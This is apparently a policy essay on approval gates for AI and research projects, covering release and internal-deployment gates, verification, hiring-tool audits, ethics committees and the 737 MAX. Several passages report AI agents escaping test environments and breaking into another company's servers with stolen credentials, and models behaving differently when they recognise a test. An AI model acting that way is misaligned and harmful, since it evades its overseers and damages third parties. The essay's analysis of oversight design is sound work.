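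Supporters can answer the point about start-ups fairly easily, since a law can exempt everyone except the few companies that train the largest models. SB 53 and the original FRONTIER Act both reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. The complaint about pacing is harder to answer, because if every company may improve only at the same speed, their ranking will tend to stay fixed. A rule could reduce this effect by limiting only the companies at the frontier and letting others catch up.

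The kind of law the company asks for also matters. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The draft is better evidence of regulatory capture than the November plan, which would let the government interfere with Anthropic's own training.

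Regulatory capture is a danger, but letting AI companies regulate themselves gives them even more control. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress allows self-regulation. A better protection is for the government to set the thresholds, pay the evaluators, and bar them from taking jobs at companies they have just inspected.

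### What these gates leave out

Release gates for frontier models cover a narrow part of ethics, with thresholds that concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm spread thinly over many people doesn't count, however large the total. A model that gave slightly worse advice to a million women than to a million men would not come near any of these thresholds.

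In 2025, two leading AI companies made opposite decisions about whether manipulation belonged in the safety frameworks they use when releasing models. OpenAI's framework no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and the company handles them through its usage rules instead, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

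No pass condition requires an estimate of how many people a model might put out of work, even though company leaders worry about AI's effects on jobs. Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among the main risks of AI, alongside bioterrorism and loss of control. None of the five principles in his November plan deals with that disruption directly, though slower progress would give workers more time to adjust.

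There are decent reasons for this narrow scope. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a hiring tool's fairness depends on the employer's data and how the employer uses the scores. The checks on high-risk uses described earlier can better examine that. A release gate that covered everything would also take longer and might distract reviewers from the rare failures that could kill thousands.

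But some problems arise inside the model, and only its developer can fix them. If a model has memorised private medical records from its training data, a hospital or bank that uses it can do little about that. Many people also use chatbots directly, so no later gate protects them. A release gate should therefore include tests for leaked personal data and for large differences in how well the model serves different groups. Failing these tests would require a different remedy from failing the tests for catastrophic risks. A modest gap in performance between languages could lead to a deadline for repair, while a model that helped novices make weapons should stay unreleased.

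### Models used inside the company

A gate at public release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A company uses its newest model internally before release, and the model may write code, run experiments and help train its successor. It could damage the company's systems, or a thief could copy it, before anyone has completed a system card. The ARI letter cited recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes, and it asked for closer examination before internal and external deployment. Jacobs said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

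Existing frameworks only partly address the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's framework covers misalignment during internal use. An online critique called this a great improvement on the previous version but found the planned safeguards inadequate. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. California's SB 53 requires only reports on internal risks, so the state may learn about a danger without the power to stop it.

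Testers have to run a model to test it, so a company can't complete every test before anyone uses the model. The gates should therefore depend on what the model is allowed to do. A small team could test a new model on isolated computers without prior approval. The first gate would come before the model got access to the internet, to the company's main code or to large numbers of employees. The second would come before it did substantial work on its successor, and the last before public release.

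The pass conditions for internal use would also differ from those for public release. Filters that block strangers' questions about viruses matter little when the users are the company's own engineers. The internal gates should test whether the model stays within its permissions, whether monitors detect when it doesn't, and whether staff can shut it down and undo its work. A model might pass these tests and still be unfit for public release, or the reverse.

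Requiring review before internal use will slow companies' research, and they will object. Companies produce new versions far more often than they release them, so a full review of each would be impractical. Reviewers could approve a range of minor changes in advance and require a new review when a model's abilities or permissions grow beyond that range. Someone outside the company should make the final decision before a model works on its successor, because that is the step where a wrong approval could affect every later model and where the company gains most from going ahead. Of the three bills, the SAFE draft comes closest to this arrangement, with government evaluators testing models before internal use.

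## Verifying that a gate was applied

People outside a project usually learn about a gate from the organisation's own statement that a system passed it. To check that statement, they need to answer four questions:

- Did the review take place before the work went ahead?
- Was the evidence true?
- Is the system now in use the one that the gate authority reviewed?
- Has the organisation kept to the conditions since then?

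A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a hiring tool could pass an honest review in March, but if the vendor replaced its model in April, the model in use would not be the one that was reviewed.

### Dating the decision

The simplest way to check timing is to compare the date of the decision with the date the work started. Someone outside the project team has to vouch for the decision date, because anyone can backdate a document on their own computer. Medical researchers deal with this by registering trials in public databases before they enrol patients. A regulator or funder could keep a similar register of gate decisions, listing the project's name, the step approved, the gate authority and the date.

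The entry needs to name the step because "before the work" can mean several things. A company can truthfully say it approved a model before release even if hundreds of its engineers had already used the model for weeks.

A reliable date doesn't show that anyone read the evidence file. According to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, noted in 1996 that some research ethics boards spent only a minute or two on each review. A date also doesn't show that the evidence was true, or even that the board existed.

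### The undercover test of 2009

The GAO tested both points. Between January 2008 and March 2009, its investigators made up a medical device, a company to manufacture it and a board to review research. The company and the board each used a mailbox as an office.

The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators used information from the internet to write a deliberately vague plan for testing it on people, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. They sent the plan to three real commercial boards, which they chose because the initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards'.

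One board approved the study by seven votes to none. It did not assess the risk because the investigators had told it that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The plan mentioned safety tests on animals, but the board never saw the results. The board described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". Before approving the study, it asked for minor edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

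The other two boards asked for so much detail that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal results, and the other wanted the diagram where the researcher would record the incisions. A member of that board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

The invented review board also fooled people. The investigators advertised it online and in newspapers, promising "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators turned down the work and destroyed the company's documents. Five more companies made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board through an online form and listed it in a public directory. Researchers must also file a declaration called an "assurance" with the department before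 they can receive federal money for studies on people. The department then approved an assurance from the invented device company that named the invented board as the reviewer.

Officials told the GAO that they did not check whether registrations and assurances were factual. Three employees handled about 600 of them a month. The law required the department to consider whether a named board was adequate, but the director of the office responsible said this would take more staff. Officials also said that checking registrations more closely would not be worthwhile even with more resources, and that the later funding process would probably catch anyone who had lied on an assurance. However, a company could use the assurance for purposes other than funding. Representatives of one of the stricter boards said that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

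With one approval from three boards, the 95% interval for the share of all boards that would have approved the study runs from just under 1% to about 91%. That range assumes a random sample, but the investigators had picked boards with light paperwork. The test does prove that a fraudulent study could be approved, and that an official listing was no evidence that a board was real. It also suggests that boards were worse at checking documents than at judging danger, since two of the three saw that the study was risky but all three missed the forgeries.

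The test is 17 years old, so it is poor evidence about boards today. A rule that took effect in July 2009 required more boards to register, but registration alone would not have stopped an invented board that registered willingly. Regulators could test AI ethics boards the same way, by submitting an invented project with a false certificate, because reading genuine files would not show how a board responds to a fake one.

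### Repeating the tests

A reviewer can verify a licence or an official clearance by asking whoever issued it. A test result usually comes from the project itself, so an outsider has to repeat the test. The outsider should use new cases, because a developer can tune a system to pass known ones. They should also ask for the raw data from every run.

A different result doesn't prove the original was false. In the earlier hiring example, a test on 200 applicants per group gave an interval of 0.52 to 1.03 for the ratio. With samples that small, a vendor could honestly report 0.9 for a tool and an outsider get 0.7.

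A matching result shows only that the tool gets a similar score on that kind of test, not that the tool is fair. If both tests used graduates applying for office jobs, they would provide little evidence of whether the tool is fair to people applying for warehouse jobs.

### Checking that it is the same system

A test covers only the version that the testers had. To show that the same version is in use, an organisation can record its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and even a slight change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common formula, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The formula is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to work out a model from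 its fingerprint, so a company can publish the fingerprint on the day of approval and keep the model secret.

A hiring tool's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), the other software it can use, its filters and the data it looks up, so the evidence file should list a fingerprint for each. An inspector can later recompute the fingerprints on the running system and see which parts have changed.

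But the comparison can't show whether a change matters. The table gives some examples for an approved hiring tool.

| Change | Do the fingerprints still match? | Does the tool need a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt | No | Probably not, if the standard tests give the same results |
| The prompt now tells the tool to mark down career breaks | No | Yes, because this could disadvantage women |
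| The tool gains permission to send rejections by itself | No | Yes, because a person no longer decides |
| The database of job descriptions updates every night | No | Not if the approval covered routine updates |
| An outside skills-testing service changes its scoring | Yes | Probably, because applicants' rankings could change |

The gate authority needs re-review triggers based on a change's likely effects, such as changes to who makes the final decision or which data the tool uses. If it relied on mismatches alone, this tool would go back to the gate every morning, and nobody would review the change at the skills-testing service. For smaller changes, the authority can require the team to rerun a fixed set of tests.

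Fingerprints also can't verify copies that the inspector never sees. A company could show the approved model on one server and run another model elsewhere. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they loaded, which makes this harder, but only on machines the inspector knows about.

### Logs and inspections

Suppose the gate authority approved the hiring tool on condition that a recruiter reviews every rejection. A log can record the tool's version, the score, the recruiter's decision and the time spent on each case. If a recruiter confirmed 400 rejections in three seconds each, the company has effectively broken the condition, even though it formally complied.

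The company keeps the log and could edit it. One protection is to include in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recompute all the later ones, and an outsider with a copy of a recent fingerprint would notice the change. This protects entries only after they are made, so it doesn't stop staff from recording something false or using the tool without logging it.

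Inspectors can catch some of this by watching people use the tool, interviewing staff and comparing the log with other records, such as the number of rejection letters sent. But they see only a few days of the year, and staff may behave better on those days. An annual declaration, such as those submitted by AI officers in British defence organisations, covers the whole year but depends on what colleagues tell the person signing it.

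### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* relies on outside tests and public notices to check hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

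An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or scores them above the median. The law sets no limit on the result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The gate therefore requires someone to measure the bias, but it is up to applicants, courts and other regulators to respond.

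Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list built largely from firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings.

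| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and employers of shop or warehouse staff may behave differently.

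### Why a missing notice is not a breach

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so the same software can be covered at one firm and not at another. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and an outsider can't see how it weighs the tool's output.

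An employer with nothing on its website may therefore have no such tool, may believe that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, knowingly or without knowing the law exists. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing document is a breach.

The number of posted audits is consistent with very different compliance rates, depending on how many employers used covered tools. If the law covered all 14 of the New York recruiters that posted audits, and 10% of the 267 used covered tools, about 27 should have posted an audit and roughly half did. If 80% used them, about 214 should have posted one and only about 7% did. When the researchers contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

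The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of their 386 ratios between groups were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives its opponents evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the law's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

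Even the published audits are hard to track. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, in 44 reports, from the law's first 16 months. The city had no central collection, and employers or auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so someone who looked later could not tell whether the employer had a valid audit a year earlier. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

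One recommendation is a central repository that preserves old audits. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, and to explain any claim that it is exempt. Failing to file a declaration would then be a breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

### The audit of New York's enforcement

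The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had at least published something, so compliance among other companies may well be worse.

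DCWP relies mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence because most complaints may not be reaching it.

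DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints, and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

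### Verifying what frontier developers claim

California's SB 53 also leaves companies to describe their own safety practices, and someone has to check whether those descriptions are true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that the state trust companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and give government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

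The report identifies several early choices that will shape the system, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It argues that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

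The level of detail is probably the most important of these choices for verification. Nobody can check a promise to test a model "thoroughly", but if a company promises to run a named test on the final version and send the results to the state before release, an outsider can check the date, the model's fingerprint and the data.

The checker must also be independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking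 that can withstand deception. It also proposes that auditors examine models used inside the company.

California has started to regulate AI evaluators. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SB 813 provides for the state to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Governor Newsom signed it along with AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The outside auditors under the White House Accord are due to start much sooner, but the AI companies hire them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, for example if a company could use a lenient auditor's certificate as a defence in court.

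Independence is hard to secure in such a small field because frontier companies often want to hire the people who know enough to check them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has duties under SB 53. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit it.

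Paying for verification is a further problem. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Stan reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the billing units for AI use, covered by credits that OpenAI paid for. METR published a detailed report in late August, and the funding does not prove that it was lenient. But few nonprofits could afford such an inquiry alone, so in practice the company under investigation can decide whether one takes place.

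### Staff who talk to evaluators

Employees may know things that logs don't record, such as a manager's instruction to leave a bad test run out of the evidence file. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage AI risks when they report concerns to a regulator or inside the company, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a law firm's summary written before Newsom signed the bill. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report. A report is not proof, because the employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. An absence of reports is even weaker evidence, because staff may have seen no problem or may be afraid to report one.

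A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this kind of contact. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

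*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave a different account in an internal memo and a public statement. In the public statement, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publicly specify what the three had shared or with whom.

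Outsiders don't have enough detail to choose between these accounts. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff don't know exactly what they may share, so they have a reason to tell evaluators less.

Companies need some control over what employees share, because a careless employee could reveal customers' data or an unfixed security flaw. A company and its evaluator could agree on the limits in writing before an inquiry starts. The agreement should list what staff may share and let the evaluator interview them without a manager present. If the company suspects that someone has broken the agreement, an outsider should review the case before anyone is dismissed. Legal protection may also need to go further. Fisher Phillips describes SB 53 as covering reports to regulators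 and reports inside the company, so a researcher who takes a concern to a private evaluator such as METR may have less protection than one who takes it to the state.

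## How often gates decide wrongly, and what they cost

An outsider can check the date, the evidence and the version of a system without learning whether the gate authority decided correctly. Even a careful, well-documented review can end in approval of a dangerous system or refusal of a good one. Making a gate stricter usually reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals, and making it more lenient usually has the opposite effect.

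### The arithmetic of two errors

Suppose that 10 of every 100 projects submitted to a gate are unacceptable, and that the gate refuses 80% of those and, by mistake, 10% of the rest. It refuses 8 unacceptable projects and approves the other 2 (false clearances). It also refuses 9 of the 90 acceptable projects (false refusals), so more than half of its 17 refusals are wrong.

This gate makes 11 mistakes, while one that approved everything would make 10. It is still the better gate if the 8 false clearances it prevents would do more harm than its 9 false refusals. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of a gate, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

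A second gate with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first gate's, would let through 20% of the 2 remaining unacceptable projects, or 0.4 on average. But it would also refuse 10% of the 81 acceptable projects that passed the first gate.

| Arrangement | False clearances | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10 | 0 |
| One gate | 2 | 9 |
| Two gates with independent errors | 0.4 | 17.1 |
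| Two gates that always make the same errors | 2 | 9 |

The first gate refuses about one acceptable project for each unacceptable one it stops, and the second refuses about five. The second gate is worth adding if a false clearance is more than five times as harmful as a false refusal, which is plausible for a chatbot that might recommend a lethal dose but not for software that sorts invoices.

The weak assumption is that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading test results, the second may catch nothing the first missed. The second could also miss the same unacceptable projects but refuse different acceptable ones, leaving 2 false clearances and 17 false refusals. Reviewers at a second gate therefore need their own evidence, such as tests they run themselves.

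### What studies of ethics boards have measured

A gate's error rates are hard to calculate because it is hard to find out which projects were really unacceptable. A refused project never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have been harmless, and the harm from an approved one may take years to appear. Researchers have mostly measured whether boards agree with one another, which is easier.

In the most realistic of these tests, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016, *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*) sent an identical application to 12 UK research ethics committees, whose members did not know that others had it too. The proposed trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial, and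 three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

If opt-out consent was acceptable, three committees made a false refusal, and if it wasn't, nine made a false clearance, so at least a quarter of them were wrong. Even if reasonable people can disagree about consent and neither answer was an error, the trial's approval depended on which committee happened to receive it, which is hard to justify to a researcher or a parent.

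Only 27 of the 88 committees invited to join the test agreed to take part, and the 12 came from that group. The researchers had also decided in advance to insist on opt-out consent, so they may have provoked refusals that ordinary negotiation would have avoided.

Two exercises run by England's Health Research Authority produced similar splits. Six of the 15 committees that reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections gave an unfavourable opinion, as did five of the 20 that reviewed a study of boxes for babies who sleep beside their parents. The rest gave provisional opinions, which ask for changes or answers before a final decision. The committees knew these were exercises and couldn't question the researchers, which may have made them more negative than usual.

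The committees also differed widely in what worried them. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, sorted the comments into themes and calculated the share of each committee's themes that more than half of the committees had raised. This share averaged 23% for the herbal medicine trial, 35% for the sleeping boxes and 32% for the trial in premature babies. On average, then, most of the themes a committee raised were raised by no more than half of the committees.

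Boards do agree when a project is less contentious. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, followed a study of patients with brain injuries through review at 66 centres in 18 countries, and no board rejected it. Countries still classified the study differently, with fourteen treating it as purely observational and France and Hungary treating it as interventional.

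### Whether boards protect anyone

Twelve committees can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that they protect participants. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) warned that audits and accreditation look mainly at a committee's structure and procedures, so they can't show whether participants are safer.

Later research hasn't filled the gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 empirical articles on ethics review and reported that there were no agreed criteria for judging it. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* summarises an earlier systematic review of 43 studies of US boards. The "outcomes" in those studies included differences between boards' decisions on matters such as consent and compensation, which show inconsistency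 but not how participants fared.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 US boards had never assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody had a validated measure. Both agencies inspect boards for compliance with the rules, but the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need 450 years to visit each of the roughly 1,800 organisations that run the boards. The other agency, the Food and Drug Administration, averaged 133 inspections a year. It later found that independent boards, which are separate from the institutions doing the research, reviewed about half the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection.

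GAO recommended that the agencies examine ways to measure effectiveness, including mock applications, and adopt them where appropriate. The agencies held meetings and took expert advice. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the health department had not adopted any new measure of effectiveness.

### How reliable AI reviews are

No comparable error rates exist for AI gates. Catapang's protocol would estimate them for automated gates, but so far researchers have mostly measured how consistently people rate AI systems.

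In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one point of each other in 97%. A one-point difference can still change a gate's decision. If the pass mark is 2, a control scored 1 fails and a control scored 2 passes. The assessors disagreed most where a document described a control but the software contained nothing they could inspect. A gate could avoid many of these disputes by counting only controls that have direct evidence.

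*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of AI agents, compares gate decisions by different panels. On two of the capabilities its gates cover, the panels mostly agreed about which agents fell short, with scores of 0.82 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On two others the scores were 0.25 and 0.42, so whether an agent failed depended heavily on who judged it.

Expert reviewers can disagree most when the stakes are highest, as three experts did when they rated the safety of AI answers about mental health (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026). Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The rest came from measurement error and disagreement between the experts. This disagreement was systematic and reflected different clinical approaches, so averaging the scores would produce a compromise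 that all of them might reject. A gate authority in this position should choose a clinical standard first and then ask experts to apply it.

A gate authority could measure the reliability of its AI gates cheaply. It could check consistency by sending a random sample of files to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's decision. It could also submit invented projects undercover, which would reveal some false clearances.

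### Why unacceptable projects get through

A gate's designers can anticipate some causes of false clearances. One is that vendors tune their products to the gate's test. For example, a gate might always check hiring tools with the same 500 pairs of CVs, each pair identical except for the first name. A vendor that fixes every pair that the tool scores differently will eventually pass, even if the tool still marks down graduates of women's colleges. The vendor needn't be dishonest, because fixing failed cases is normal engineering. Another cause is that some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

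The applicant usually also decides what to test, which results to include and how to describe the system. The boards in the undercover test of 2009 failed to catch a forged document, but even reviewers who would catch one can't easily detect a test result that the applicant left out.

Reviewers face pressure to approve when they work for the applicant, depend on its fees or know that a launch date is close. They may also feel pressure because they believe that the project will go ahead anyway and that objecting would only damage their careers.

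Finally, teams can avoid review by classifying changes as minor. Suppose a hiring tool passes with a ratio of 0.88 between two groups' selection rates, and the rules require a new review only if an update lowers the ratio by 0.02 or more. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.01 would bring it to 0.78 without any review. Comparing each update with the last approved version, rather than with the previous one, would trigger a review at the second update.

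### The Boeing 737 MAX

All four causes contributed to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Aviation has an unusually strong approval system. Airliners worldwide were averaging one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by US agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities.

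The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

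Boeing presented MCAS as a small change. In 2013 its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. They warned in their minutes that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. The agency did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not identify it as one, according to the inspector general's audit reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021).

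In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed. Hours after the approval, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA's test pilots learned of the change that summer, but Boeing played it down in briefings to other FAA staff.

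The FAA also did not have the most worrying test result. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

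The FAA let selected Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the simulator result and should have raised the alarm. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". Boeing's compliance organisation had 1,500 people, while the FAA office that dealt with it had 47.

Boeing also designed the 737 MAX to avoid a training requirement meant to protect passengers, and it left out a safety feature partly for that reason. One of its design objectives was that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. If the FAA had required that training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft, or $200 million on its 200 firm orders. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator because of its cost and because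 it might have jeopardised this objective.

Democratic staff wrote the House report in harsh language, but separate investigations support its central point that the approval process itself was weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products, which lets a manufacturer leave unaffected parts of an aircraft out of the assessment. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how pilots would respond. The Department of Transportation's inspector general's office also concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The office still lists its recommendation to update the rule as open.

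The gate was not the only cause. The day before the first crash, another crew had stopped the same fault by switching off power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. That omission contributed to the crash, although a safe design should not depend on a perfect log entry.

The FAA also acted too slowly after the first crash. It issued emergency instructions for pilots within two weeks, but did not start asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS until January 2019. Its resulting report was still going through management review when the second aircraft crashed. A gate authority that may have cleared a dangerous system needs the power to suspend that system during an investigation, and a rule for when to use that power.

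### What refusal and delay cost

Refusals and delays can also hurt people, and those people are harder to identify than the victims of a disaster like this. The trial in premature babies aimed to prevent a gut disease that affects about 500 babies a year in the UK and kills about a third of them. If the better feeding practice prevented one case in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 50 more cases and 17 more deaths. Both practices were already in common use, so if the trial had been stopped, babies would still have been fed both ways and doctors would not have learned which was worse.

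The exercise itself caused no such delay, because the researchers had always planned to apply separately for real approval. The committees that refused were also protecting something important. One wanted parents to sign a form, whether to join or to opt out, so that they understood what they were agreeing to. But a committee that refuses a trial for this reason should weigh that protection against the benefit the result might bring to babies.

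Delay affects every project, including the ones that pass. Timmers and colleagues found that the brain injury study took a median of 114 days to get the approvals it needed at each centre, with a range of 1 to 535 days. If the 81 acceptable projects that pass the first gate in the earlier example each waited 114 days, they would lose about 25 years in total. Some of that time improves projects, but much of it goes on paperwork. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a Canadian project that had to apply to 16 boards, each with a different form, and approval took between 4 and 443 days.

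This burden is heavier for small teams. An evidence file that costs $100,000 to prepare would take up 0.2% of a $50 million budget but 20% of a $500,000 one. A large company can also move its engineers to other work during a six-month wait, while a start-up may run out of money.

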